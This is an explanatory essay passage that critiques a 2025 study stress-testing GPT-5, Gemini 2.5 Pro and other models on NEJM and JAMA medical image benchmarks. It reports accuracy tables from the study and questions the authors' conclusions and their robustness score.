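In medicine, a misleading clean score could do real harm. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six medical benchmarks. The models are no longer current. Most of the stress tests used multiple-choice cases from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each case had a short text and one or more images.

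Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM cases and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 84.8% on the JAMA cases with images. Without them, o3 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.9%, so their equal scores with images did not predict how well each would do from the text alone.

Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM cases that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. In many of them, the only text is "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. They also replaced all four wrong options with diagnoses from unrelated cases. The table shows accuracy in percent; random guessing would score 20%.

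| Model | Original options, no image | Original options, image | Unrelated options, no image | Unrelated options, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7 | 66.3 | 20.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 67.4 | 17.1 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 37.7 | 61.7 | 20.0 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 33.7 | 58.9 | 17.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 46.3 | 2.3 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o mostly refused to answer without an image, which is the right response but scores close to zero. The other four models did much better than chance with the original options but no better than chance with unrelated ones. Their correct guesses must therefore have depended on the original options, either because the questions were in their training data or because the right diagnosis stands out among plausible alternatives.

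The last column is evidence that the models do use the images. With unrelated options, the image raises GPT-5's accuracy by 71 points. This version is easier, since seeing that a picture shows skin may be enough to rule out four diseases of other organs, but a model still has to use the image to do that.

Shuffling the order of the options had less effect. GPT-5's accuracy fell 5.7 points without images and rose 4.6 points with them. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of shortcuts and say the gain may be random variation. But on 175 questions, these are changes of ten and eight answers, so chance could explain either.

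In the most direct test of image use, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with one showing a disease from the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. A model that ignored the new picture would keep its old answer and score close to zero, but GPT-5 switched to the new correct answer about half the time. The replacement pictures came from an image search and may be harder to diagnose. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have changed, but they don't report how well doctors do on the new pictures.

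They also don't report how often the models kept the original answer when the picture changed, which would show whether the models were ignoring it. Two of their published examples allow a small count. Five models saw three replacement pictures for each question and made 15 errors in 30 attempts, but only five of those errors repeated the original diagnosis. For one picture, labeled as a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered "Paget disease", which suggests that the picture was ambiguous or unrepresentative.

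Gu and colleagues combine their tests into a robustness score from 0 to 1 and argue that newer models may be as brittle as older ones or more so. Their formula, applied to their published accuracies, gives GPT-4o about 0.95, o4-mini and o3 0.85, GPT-5 0.83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.82. This is nearly the reverse of the models' order by accuracy, and the opposite of what INFACT's score shows. Much of the reversal comes from the formula, which counts improvement with easier options as a weakness. It also gives GPT-4o a perfect mark for the replaced pictures because its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.7%, although that is still ten points below GPT-5's.
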